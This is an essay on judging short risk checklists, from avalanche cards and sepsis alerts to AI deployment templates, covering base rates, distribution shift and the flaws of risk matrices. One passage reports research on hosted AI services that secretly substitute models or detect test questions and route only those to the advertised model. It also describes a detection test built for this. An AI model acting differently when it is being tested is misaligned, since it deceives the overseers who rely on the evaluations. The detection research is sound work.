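Avalanches killed 29 people in western Canada in the winter of 2002–03, almost twice the usual number. Courses at the time taught amateurs a simplified version of the professionals' method, which many lacked the experience to apply. Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues, in *The Avaluator*, describe the alternative that they designed, a waterproof pocket card that the Canadian Avalanche Association published in 2006. One side helps with planning a trip. The other side, called Obvious Clues, is for deciding whether to cross a particular slope. In paraphrase, it asks:

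1. Have slabs of snow avalanched in the area in the last 48 hours?
2. Has snow, wind or rain added a significant load in the last 48 hours?
3. Is this an obvious avalanche path or starting zone?
4. Would gullies, trees or cliffs make it worse to be caught?
5. Is the regional danger rating "considerable" or higher?
6. Are there signs of unstable snow, such as cracking or hollow sounds?
7. Has sun, rain or warm air recently melted much of the surface?

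The skier counts the yes answers on the card. Two or fewer mean normal caution, three or four mean extra caution, and five or more mean "not recommended".

A booklet that came with the card gave a "prevention value" for each possible limit on the number of clues, meaning the share of past accidents that would not have happened if the victims had kept to that limit. For a limit of four clues, the value was 77%. A prevention value is a hit rate that assumes everyone obeys the card.

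### The incomplete reports

The psychologist Bob Uttl and his colleagues could not reproduce the 77%. *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context* (Uttl, McDouall and colleagues) traces the difference to missing entries. The card's developers started with 751 American accident reports and kept only the 252 with answers to all seven questions. (Other papers by the same critics put the starting number at about 1,400.) Uttl and his colleagues kept the incomplete reports and counted a clue as absent unless a report mentioned it. On that basis, the card would have prevented 14% of more than 1,000 accidents in Canada and the United States.

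Dropping incomplete reports does no harm if entries go missing at random, but a survivor who waded through fresh snow will probably mention it, while one who saw no melting has little reason to say so. *Meaning of Missing Values in Eyewitness Recall and Accident Records* (Uttl and Kisinger, 2010) tested this with 240 students, who each watched a car crash from a feature film and wrote down everything they remembered. Of those whose scene had rain or snow, 83% mentioned it, but only 4% of the others mentioned its absence, although a questionnaire showed that most had noticed.

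If avalanche witnesses behave the same way and mention each clue independently, an accident with five clues is about 21 times as likely to produce a complete report as one with four (0.83/0.04). Complete reports would then come mostly from accidents with many clues, which are the ones the card flags. The real bias must be milder, because a third of the 751 reports were complete, whereas at the students' rates only 27% would have been complete even if every accident had shown all seven clues.

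The 14%, by contrast, is probably too low, so it is safer to read it as a minimum. In the experiment, 17% of students left out rain or snow that was there. If reports left out each clue at that rate, an accident with exactly five clues would have all five in its report only 39% of the time (0.83⁵), and the re-analysis would wrongly count the rest as accidents the card missed.

Other estimates fall between the two figures. The snow scientist James Floyer, who reviewed the card for the Canadian Avalanche Centre, got 48% from 100 American accidents, according to the Calgary Herald's *Is there a problem with the Avaluator?* (2009). Uttl, McDouall and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Avaluator Avalanche Accident Prevention Card 2.0*, cite Gauthier's later study of Canadian accidents, which put the true value between 21.1% and 80.2%, depending on what the missing entries mean.

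### Seven coins

Even an exact prevention value would not show that the card distinguishes dangerous slopes from safe ones. Uttl and two co-authors illustrated this in 2010 with a rule in which the skier tosses seven coins and stays off the slope if five or more land heads. That happens in 29 of the 128 equally likely results, so the rule would have prevented about 22.7% of past accidents. The card would have prevented between 9% and 21% in the re-analyses that count missing clues as absent.

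The coins carry no information about snow. They prevent 22.7% of accidents only because they stop 22.7% of all trips. A rule is informative if it stops a larger share of the trips that would end in an accident than of the trips that would end safely, and accident reports give only the first share.

The coin comparison shows that the percentage of accidents prevented is a poor measure of a card's quality, so a low percentage doesn't mean the card is bad. A card that prevented 77% of accidents would be useless if it also stopped 77% of safe trips. But a card that prevented only 14% would be quite informative if it stopped 2% of safe trips, because the slopes it flagged would be about seven times as dangerous as the average.

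The critics are sometimes careless about this too. Uttl and colleagues point out that avalanche accidents in Canada increased after the card came out. But the card's creators say the number of people going into the backcountry was also growing fast, so the increase is weak evidence about the card's effect.

### The card authors' side

Haegeli and colleagues recognized the problem before their critics raised it. They considered risk the most intuitive measure for such decisions, but found it too difficult to collect reasonably accurate data on how many people travel where. They used prevention values instead, and accepted that this made the card "primarily an awareness tool" that cannot predict whether a slope will avalanche. McCammon and Hägeli (2004) also considered the downside of stopping people. In *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States*, they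 scored five methods on accidents prevented, how much terrain each leaves open, and ease of use. The obvious clues method most often scored best.

On the dropped reports, McCammon told the Calgary Herald that serious accidents bring in professional rescuers, whose reports are reliable. Floyer, who wanted the percentages removed, agreed that the authors' records were better than his. John Kelly of the Canadian Avalanche Centre defended the questions because they direct a skier's attention to the most important factors.

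Kelly's argument defends the card well as a reminder. But "not recommended" is a sorting decision, and a skier who reads that a limit of four clues would have prevented 77% of accidents will naturally take the figure as a forecast. The second edition of the card, in 2010, omitted the percentages and added questions about the slope's steepness, its shape, and persistent weak layers in the snow. Haegeli based this edition on the expertise of professional guides, and Uttl and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check how he arrived at the new cut-offs.

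### Counting the trips that ended well

Albi Sole, who coordinated avalanche courses at the University of Calgary, told the Herald that the prevention values leave out everyone who went out and didn't get caught. "You will never get that information," he said. Skiers in Switzerland have since supplied some of it by sharing GPS tracks of their tours. *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken* (Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2021) compared 784 accidents over 14 winters with 2.1 million points spaced ten metres apart along tracks through avalanche terrain.

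There were 353 accidents at danger level 2, "moderate", and 401 at level 3, "considerable", only 14% more. But according to the tracks, the skiers covered almost three times as much ground at level 2, so the risk per point was 3.2 times as high at level 3.

The tracks are a tiny sample of all ski touring, so the absolute risk remains unknown. The relative risk does not depend on the size of the sample. If *A* is the number of accidents and *T* the number of recorded points, the risk in condition 1 relative to condition 2 is approximately

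(*A*₁ / *T*₁) / (*A*₂ / *T*₂).

The unknown share of touring that skiers record cancels out, provided it is the same in both conditions.

*Improving Avalanche Risk Assessment for Backcountry Ski Tours* (Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2024) used 1,250 accidents and 57,800 kilometres of tracks to compare four methods that combine the avalanche forecast with terrain features. The table shows what happens in avalanche terrain if skiers avoid every point a method rates as elevated or high risk.

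| Method | Accidents prevented (hits) | Travelled points ruled out (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical Reduction Method | 87% | 29% |
| Professional Reduction Method | 85% | 41% |
| Quantitative Reduction Method | 84% | 26% |
| SLABS | 83% | 20% |

SLABS, the team's own statistical model, comes last if the methods are judged only by how many accidents they prevent. But it prevents almost as many as the graphical method while ruling out nearly a third less ground. An even stricter rule, going out only at the lowest danger level, would prevent about 95% of accidents but also rule out about 75% of tours.

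The results give some support to short rules. The graphical method is simpler than the professional one and does better on both measures. SLABS is too complicated for mental arithmetic and needs a website, and it had an advantage because the team fitted it to the same data. The team did not test the Canadian card, so the comparison does not show whether the card beats the coins.

### What AI incident databases hold

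The closest AI equivalent to a file of accident reports is an incident database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists several, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. The AI Incident Database covers events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that it held more than 750 incidents, each supported by at least one report. At the end of April 2026, the latest incident number was 1470, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

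According to TIME, the database's entries come from news coverage, so they depend on what journalists notice and where the editors look. Atherton, one of the editors, spent part of early 2026 searching Balkan and other southeastern European media for incidents the database had missed, so some of the new entries describe old events. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Far more people and firms were using AI by 2025, so incidents per deployment may have risen or fallen.

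Many of the incidents are also ones that a deployer's template isn't designed to predict. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, attributes 35% of them to malicious actors, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Another 22%, or roughly 270 cases worldwide, involve failures or limitations of AI systems and their safety. Severity is also difficult to judge. When two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for MIT, their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

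The databases rarely include small failures. If the letting assistant files a gas leak as a boiler complaint and a plumber happens to arrive in time, no newspaper is likely to hear about it. The databases also don't count the letting agencies that ran a similar assistant all year without harm, so they have no equivalent of the Swiss tracks.

A publisher could still report how many past incidents its form would have flagged, but if the form flags a system on any yes, random answers would also score well. If seven coin tosses supplied the answers, at least one would land heads in 127 of the 128 possible results, so the form would have flagged about 99% of recorded AI incidents. The answers would also have gaps like those in the avalanche reports, because a journalist will mention that a chatbot was talking to children but will seldom mention that it handled no personal data.

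Incident databases are more useful for reminding deployers of risks, which doesn't require knowing how many similar systems worked well. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a case study on matching past incidents to particular uses of AI.

### What a pass and a flag are worth

Suppose 1,000 deployments have a base rate of 1%, so that 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. (The earlier examples used 5%.) Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless deployments that the template flags. The probability that a flagged deployment is dangerous is

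*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

and the probability that a passed deployment is dangerous is

*b*(1 − *h*) / (*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

The table applies these formulas to the seven coins, with five heads needed for a flag, and to four invented templates.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Dangerous if flagged | Dangerous if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
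| Seven coins | 22.7% | 22.7% | 2.3 | 224 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Template A | 14% | 2% | 1.4 | 20 | 6.6% | 0.88% |
| Template B | 90% | 15% | 9 | 149 | 5.7% | 0.12% |
| Template C | 90% | 50% | 9 | 495 | 1.8% | 0.20% |
| Template D | 90% | 90% | 9 | 891 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Templates B, C and D each catch nine of the ten dangerous deployments, so a publisher with only accident records could not tell them apart, even though B is useful and D is no more informative than the coins.

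Under every rule in the table, at least 99% of the passed deployments are harmless, which mostly reflects the base rate.

Template A's flags are the most informative, but a pass from it lowers the chance that a deployment is dangerous only from 1% to 0.88%. A template has to catch most dangerous deployments before a pass can reassure the owner of the letting agency. If template B passes her assistant, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about one in 840. If B flags it, the chance rises to about one in 18. A flag from B is a good reason to review the assistant more closely, but 94% of B's flags are false alarms, so it is a poor reason for a ban.

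### Measuring the two rates

Publishers can estimate a template's false-alarm rate without waiting for accidents. When 99% of deployments are harmless, the share of randomly chosen deployments that the template flags is close to its false-alarm rate. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points.

The sample should consist of systems in use, because plans can differ from practice. The University of Zurich's *Tracking the slopes* reports that people click on ski tours in areas with higher avalanche risk than they would accept in real life.

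The hit rate is much harder to measure. If a publisher follows 1,000 deployments, ten turn out to be dangerous, and the form had flagged eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The publisher also has to judge how much a period without accidents can prove, a problem that comes up again with rare catastrophic errors.

A tester could copy the Swiss design and compare the answers for past failures with those for a random sample of similar systems. The unknown share of failures that get reported cancels out only if it doesn't depend on the answers, and with AI it probably does. A chatbot that insults customers makes the news, while a back-office tool that puts urgent repairs at the bottom of the list may not. Question 2 of the Australian form, about systems that deal freely with end users, would then look more informative than it is.

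Another option is to measure something more common than accidents. Jamieson (2009) examined whether simple observations that need no digging in the snow could help to estimate the local avalanche danger, rather than whether they predicted accidents. For AI, assessors could fully examine a random sample of deployments and count those with a fault that could cause serious harm. The sample must include deployments that the form passed, because reviewing only flagged ones would never reveal a miss. Assessors could send letting assistants the same set of old messages about gas. If three out of 100 assistants that had passed filed some of these messages as routine repairs, the publisher would learn, before a tenant came to harm, that its form misses this danger.

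## Distribution shift after approval

A template could do well in all of these tests and still mislead the letting agency's owner a year later, because the tests cover deployments only as they ran when somebody examined them. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or check a system and the cases it handles in use. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call it "dataset shift" and regard it as a major cause of malfunction in medical AI.

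### What can change at the letting agency

Suppose the assistant reads a tenant's message, *x*, and must file it under the correct heading, *y*, which is either urgent or routine. Distribution shift has three main forms, depending on which part of the relationship between messages and correct headings has changed.

The inputs can change, such as when the agency takes on a block of student flats and many of the new tenants write in slang or a second language, or send a photo with no words. The assistant then gets messages unlike those the owner tested it on, but the right answer to any given message stays the same. A smell of gas, for instance, is still urgent. In symbols, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not.

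The mix of outcomes, P(*y*), can change while urgent and routine messages each look much as they did before. Say the assistant recognises 90% of urgent messages and wrongly marks 5% of routine ones as urgent. In July, two of the day's 100 messages are urgent, and the assistant misses one every five days. In January, when boilers fail, ten are urgent and it misses one a day. But 67% of its urgent flags are right in January, compared with 27% in July, so an owner who judged the assistant by its flags would think it had improved.

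The right answer to a given input can also change (a change in P(*y* | *x*)). Suppose a new law gives landlords only a few days to deal with damp. A tenant's message about black mould that was routine in spring would be urgent by autumn, even if the wording were identical. The assistant would still get full marks if the owner re-tested it on old messages and marked it against the old answers.

Real events often combine these forms. A cold spell brings more emergencies and also changes what tenants write about.

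In the fourth change, the supplier replaces the language model behind the assistant and keeps the product's name. This changes the system rather than the cases it handles, but it also makes the owner's approval out of date. The new model may be better on average and still worse at recognising a gas leak.

Some providers may also swap models dishonestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a company that sells access to a language model could secretly substitute a different model for the one it advertises. It could also mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals a partial swap. Its statistical test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the test detected this at least 69% of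 the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test is useful to specialists, but a letting agent won't run it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that ordinary users see only a fixed interface and have to check the model's identity after the fact. The agency may also buy from a software firm that rents the model from someone else and doesn't know about the swap either.

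### When the form goes out of date

Shift can also affect the population of deployments that a template sorts. Take a form written when most deployments were chatbots, which asks whether the system writes to customers without anyone reading its replies first. Suppose 50% of dangerous chatbots and 20% of harmless ones get a yes. The validity of the cue, or how often it points the right way, is then

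(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Firms then start to use agents, which carry out tasks such as paying invoices and cancelling bookings. Much of the danger now lies in what a system does, and an agent that pays the wrong people but never writes to a customer gets a no. If the question now gets a yes for 30% of dangerous deployments and 26% of harmless ones, its validity is

(0.3 × 0.74) / (0.3 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.7) = 0.55,

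which is little better than a coin toss. Among 1,000 deployments of which 50 are dangerous, a yes used to raise the probability of serious harm from 5% to about 12%. Now it raises it to about 6%.

The publisher would be slow to notice the fall from 0.80 to 0.55. Suppose it compares each serious failure with a randomly chosen harmless deployment and keeps the pairs in which the answers differ. It would need about 25 failures to collect ten such pairs. If it rewrites the question whenever the answers correctly identify the failure in six or fewer of the ten pairs, it has a 73% chance of catching the fall and a 12% chance of rewriting a question that still worked.

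The other danger is that the owner fills in a sound form correctly, but her answers later stop describing her agency. She answered no to the question about human control because staff could cancel any booking. In March the supplier adds a feature that sends contractors out at night, when no staff are at work to cancel anything.

Her staff can make an answer out of date even if the assistant gains no new features. If the assistant makes no visible mistakes for three months, the person who reads its replies may stop reading them. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist includes a question about whether an AI system has changed its users' behaviour. Their example is software for reading mammograms, which made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too much.

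### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Researchers have followed one model, the Epic Sepsis Model, through several of these changes. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018 to score hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

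Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). But it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were right. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

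Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. A low threshold may explain some of the false alarms, but it reduces misses, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned, in part, to predict what doctors had already noticed. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before any treatment or tests. Singh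 did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently, but figures that were correct under Epic's definition would not have answered a hospital's question.

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that decided on the pause, say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The alert counts can't confirm this, because they don't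 measure accuracy and because hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the first version at every site, but its behaviour varied:

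| Hospital system | AUC | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

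Shift isn't inevitable, at least over short periods. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at nine hospitals in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, and found no decline in performance over nearly six months. But old versions stay in use long after better ones appear. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

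These studies were possible because patient records eventually show who had sepsis. The letting agency keeps no comparable record of which messages its assistant should have marked urgent, so a decline like the one at Michigan could go on for months before anyone measured it.

### Are simple rules robust to change?

Supporters of short rules often call them robust. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, argue that in quickly changing situations such rules "can protect against overfitting and adapt quickly". These are separate claims. There is good evidence for the first, which is robustness to small samples. But most of the tests behind that evidence took their training and test cases from the same dataset. A cue that was right 80% of the time in the training cases was right about 80% of the time in the test cases, so the tests couldn't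 show how well a rule works when that figure falls to 55%.

Some simple rules lose much less accuracy than others after such a fall. Suppose two deployments differ on three questions, each of which independently points the right way 80% of the time. A lexicographic rule, which here follows only the most important question, is right 80% of the time, while a tally, which follows the majority, is right 90% of the time. If the top question's validity then falls to 55%, the lexicographic rule's accuracy also drops to 55%, but the tally's drops only to 82%. If all three questions fall to 55%, as might happen when agents replace chatbots, the tally is right only 57% of the time.

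*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compares intensive-care records from different periods between 2010 and 2020 in Silesia, Poland. It finds that 15 of 37 links between patients' characteristics and death changed significantly, even after adjustment for other factors. A model that combined the characteristics still ranked patients well by risk of death in the later period, because some of the changes offset each other, but it predicted too many deaths. The study calls this level drift, as opposed to structural drift, in which the model's weights need to change.

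Level drift can be large. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The paper also reports on models of kidney injury built from 2003 data and followed until 2012. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all kept ranking patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk, so using a simpler model did not prevent the drift. A template with the same problem would need a new cut-off but could keep its questions.

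Flu forecasting is the best-known case for using simple rules when conditions change. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and after Google expanded it to about 160 variables, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with the rule that this week's share will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38.

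The same study also tested an equally simple rule, that this week's share will equal the share a year earlier. Its average error was 0.73, almost twice Google's. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, concludes that the rule based on last week's figure did well because it was adaptable, not because it was simple. The poor result for the year-old figure supports her conclusion. Last week's figure already includes the effects of a new virus, so the rule is wrong once and then catches up. Castle adds that this rule can't forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially, and that a complex model can be adaptable too. A template that a deployer fills in once and then files away is as simple as the successful rule, but it relies on old information, as the failed rule did.

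Evidence from bank loans gives simple rules more modest support. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) used a British bank's records of 24-month loans to build two rules for predicting which customers would default, a simple linear one and a more complicated tree. He built both on 2,500 early customers and tested them on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The bank would have reached roughly that customer by the time it learned, two years on, which of the early customers had defaulted, so the tree's lead would already have been fading when the bank could first use it.

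Hand showed only that the tree's extra accuracy might not last, not that the linear rule would win. Friedman replied in a *Comment* that there is no reason in advance to prefer one method over another if nobody knows what kind of drift to expect. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand called his claim mild and accepted that drift may matter more in credit and fraud than in science.

Recent medical reviews are also mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which the risks predicted by logistic regression stayed closer to the truth in later periods than those from more complex models. It also cites a study of dialysis patients in which logistic regression's predicted risks were badly off. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* concludes that using few variables and adjusting a model to each hospital matter more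 than the type of model. Epic's results also support local adjustment. The first version of its model was a weighted sum with fixed weights, and the more complex, locally tuned second version beat it everywhere, though Epic had also corrected other faults.

This evidence favours AI templates that count several answers over those that rely on one, and it favours revising the rule as conditions change. It gives no reason to expect that shortness alone will keep a template working.

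### Questions that reveal a change

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their checklist for clinicians, who know their own work well but may know little about machine learning. Many of its questions are about visible events, such as new software or a new group of patients, which clinicians can notice without understanding the model. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives cases in which such a question would have helped. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its record-keeping software. Another model, for rheumatoid arthritis, had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital that served poorer patients.

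Official advice tends to be vaguer about when to look again. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate, and lists updated models, changed inputs and new uses as sources of risk. It says that teams should reassess risks "as required", for example after a model update. A government department may have people who can judge when that is. The owner of the letting agency needs the occasions written down, and she could answer questions like these:

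| Question | Change it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Has the supplier agreed in writing to tell a named person here before it changes the model, and has it done so since the last check? | A new model under the same name |
| Can the assistant do anything now that it couldn't do when we filled in the form? | A chatbot that has become an agent |
| Have we taken on a different kind of tenant or property? | New inputs |
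| Were there twice as many urgent reports last month as in the month we tested it? | A new mix of outcomes |
| Has any law or policy changed what counts as urgent? | A new right answer to the same message |
| Does the person named on the form still read the replies? | An answer that is no longer true |

She also has to know which systems to ask about. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool* starts with whether a firm keeps a record of the AI systems it uses, a question any firm can answer.

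If an answer shows that something has changed, a short test can indicate whether the change matters. The owner could keep 200 old messages about urgent problems and run them through the assistant after each update. Suppose the old model misfiled 1% of them and the new one misfiles 5%. If she investigates whenever the assistant gets more than five wrong, she will catch the decline about 94% of the time. When nothing has changed, she will get a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the supplier sends only one request in ten to the new model, the overall error rate will rise only from 1% to 1.4%, and she will notice just 6% of the time.

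Some changes will escape all of these questions, so an approval should have an expiry date. Suppose an important change happens once a year on average, at random times, and every re-check brings the approval up to date. A one-year approval is then out of date 37% of the time, and a three-month approval 12% of the time. If the questions catch four out of five changes immediately, a one-year approval is out of date 9% of the time. For an owner with little time, asking the questions whenever something happens and renewing once a year therefore works slightly better than renewing every three months without asking them. The approval has to lapse automatically if she does nothing, because a reminder is easy to ignore.

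The form needs an expiry date too, because the owner can't tell when a question is no longer valid. Medicine has a precedent in QRISK, a British tool for predicting heart disease and strokes. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, its developers update it every year with recent data and have sometimes added new predictors. The publisher of an AI template could likewise print an expiry date on each edition.

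## Rare catastrophic errors and the scores that shrink them

A system that handles almost every message well can still make a catastrophic error, meaning one that does very large and irreversible harm. The letting agency's assistant, for example, could on rare occasions file a gas leak as a routine boiler complaint, even if the owner renews her approval on time every year and nothing at the agency changes.

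Longer templates often use a risk matrix to deal with such errors. The UK government published one in September 2026 as part of its AI Risk Management Toolkit for departments and other public bodies.

### How the UK toolkit scores a catastrophe

An assessor using the toolkit rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A likelihood under 5% is "rare" and scores 1, and one over 80% scores 5. A financial loss below £10,000 scores 1, and one above £1 million scores 5. The table applies these scales to four invented risks.

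| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely nuisance | 60% | £30,000 | £18,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Occasional setback | 15% | £150,000 | £22,500 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Catastrophe | 4% | £10 million | £400,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Remote catastrophe | One in a million | £10 million | £10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. For the nuisance, the setback and the 4% catastrophe, the scores are in the reverse order of the expected losses. The two catastrophes get the same score although one is 40,000 times as likely as the other, because the lowest probability band covers everything from 5% down to almost nothing. The impact ratings also understate the differences between losses, because a 5 counts for only two and a half times as much as a 2, while a catastrophic loss on this scale is at least 20 times as large as a minor one.

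Australia's federal government rates the risks of AI projects with a grid instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. In its *Threshold assessment*, a rare but severe consequence rates "medium", which keeps unlikely disasters from being ranked lowest. But an insignificant consequence that is almost certain also rates "medium".

Some of the UK government's instructions reduce the problem. Teams may give more weight to the risks that matter most to them. Doubling the score for safety would lift both catastrophes to 10, above the nuisance, but they would still tie. When a risk has several possible outcomes, a team can use either a weighted average of the impacts or the highest one. For example, a misfiled gas leak report usually leads to an annoyed tenant and very occasionally to an explosion. If the team gives 95% of the weight to an impact of 2 and 5% to an impact of 5, the average is 2.15,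 less than half the highest impact.

The government also asks teams to look for scenarios "however unlikely they may seem", stress-test live systems, keep monitoring them and have a response plan. A team that did all this could protect people well despite a misleading score. The danger is that a busy team will sort its list by score and work down from the top. The matrix could avoid this by including a question whose answer can rule out a deployment outright, but it doesn't have one.

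The toolkit's appendix on impact has no line for death or injury. For members of the public, the top level covers delays of more than 24 hours, a rise in complaints of more than 8%, costs above £100,000 and a severe loss of trust. An assessor who relied on the appendix would have to score a tenant's death by its effect on costs, complaints and press coverage. A careful team would probably give it a 5 anyway, since the toolkit has questions about physical harm and recommends consulting experts about impacts that are hard to quantify. But the National Health Service's criteria put death at the top level (reproduced in Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*).

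### One fault, every possible likelihood

The toolkit's likelihood scale gives percentages but doesn't specify whether they apply to a single message, a year of use or the life of the project. Suppose the assistant misreads a report of a gas leak once in every 10,000 messages, and the agency gets 100 messages a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ*.

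| Period | Messages | Chance of at least one misread gas leak | Likelihood | Score if the impact is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 5 |
| One day | 100 | 1% | 1 | 5 |
| One week | 700 | 7% | 2 | 10 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 26% | 3 | 15 |
| 13 weeks | 9,100 | 60% | 4 | 20 |
| One year | 36,500 | 97% | 5 | 25 |

The same fault can thus get any likelihood rating on the scale, depending on the unit the assessor uses, which the form doesn't require them to state. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that failure rates per task, per trip and per hour are not interchangeable, and that anyone who quotes one must state the unit. Even a "task" needs a definition, because a chatbot may need several exchanges to settle one billing dispute.

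The assessor must also say what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures at scale by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate per query. It does this for three definitions of failure, the narrowest of which counts only harmful answers. For the letting agency, the multiplication gives 3.65 misread gas leaks a year. Most would do no harm, because the tenant would phone someone or a plumber would arrive in time. If one in 1,000 led to a fatal explosion, the chance of a death in any year would be about one in 270, which counts as "rare".

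For a supplier with 1,000 such customers, the same figures imply between three and four fatal explosions a year. The supplier would have to rate a death "almost certain" and score it 25, while each of its customers could honestly score it 5. A form for deployers can reduce this gap by specifying a time period and asking for the expected number of failures in that period, both for the deployer and across all the supplier's customers.

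### When a matrix does worse than a coin

The reversed ranking in the first table is an example of a general problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. The simplest matrix has two levels of likelihood and two of severity. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5. The true risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if both values are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise.

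Now suppose that more severe hazards are less likely, so that likelihood = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65. It rates "medium", and its true risk is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35. It rates "low", but its true risk is 0.14, more than twice as much.

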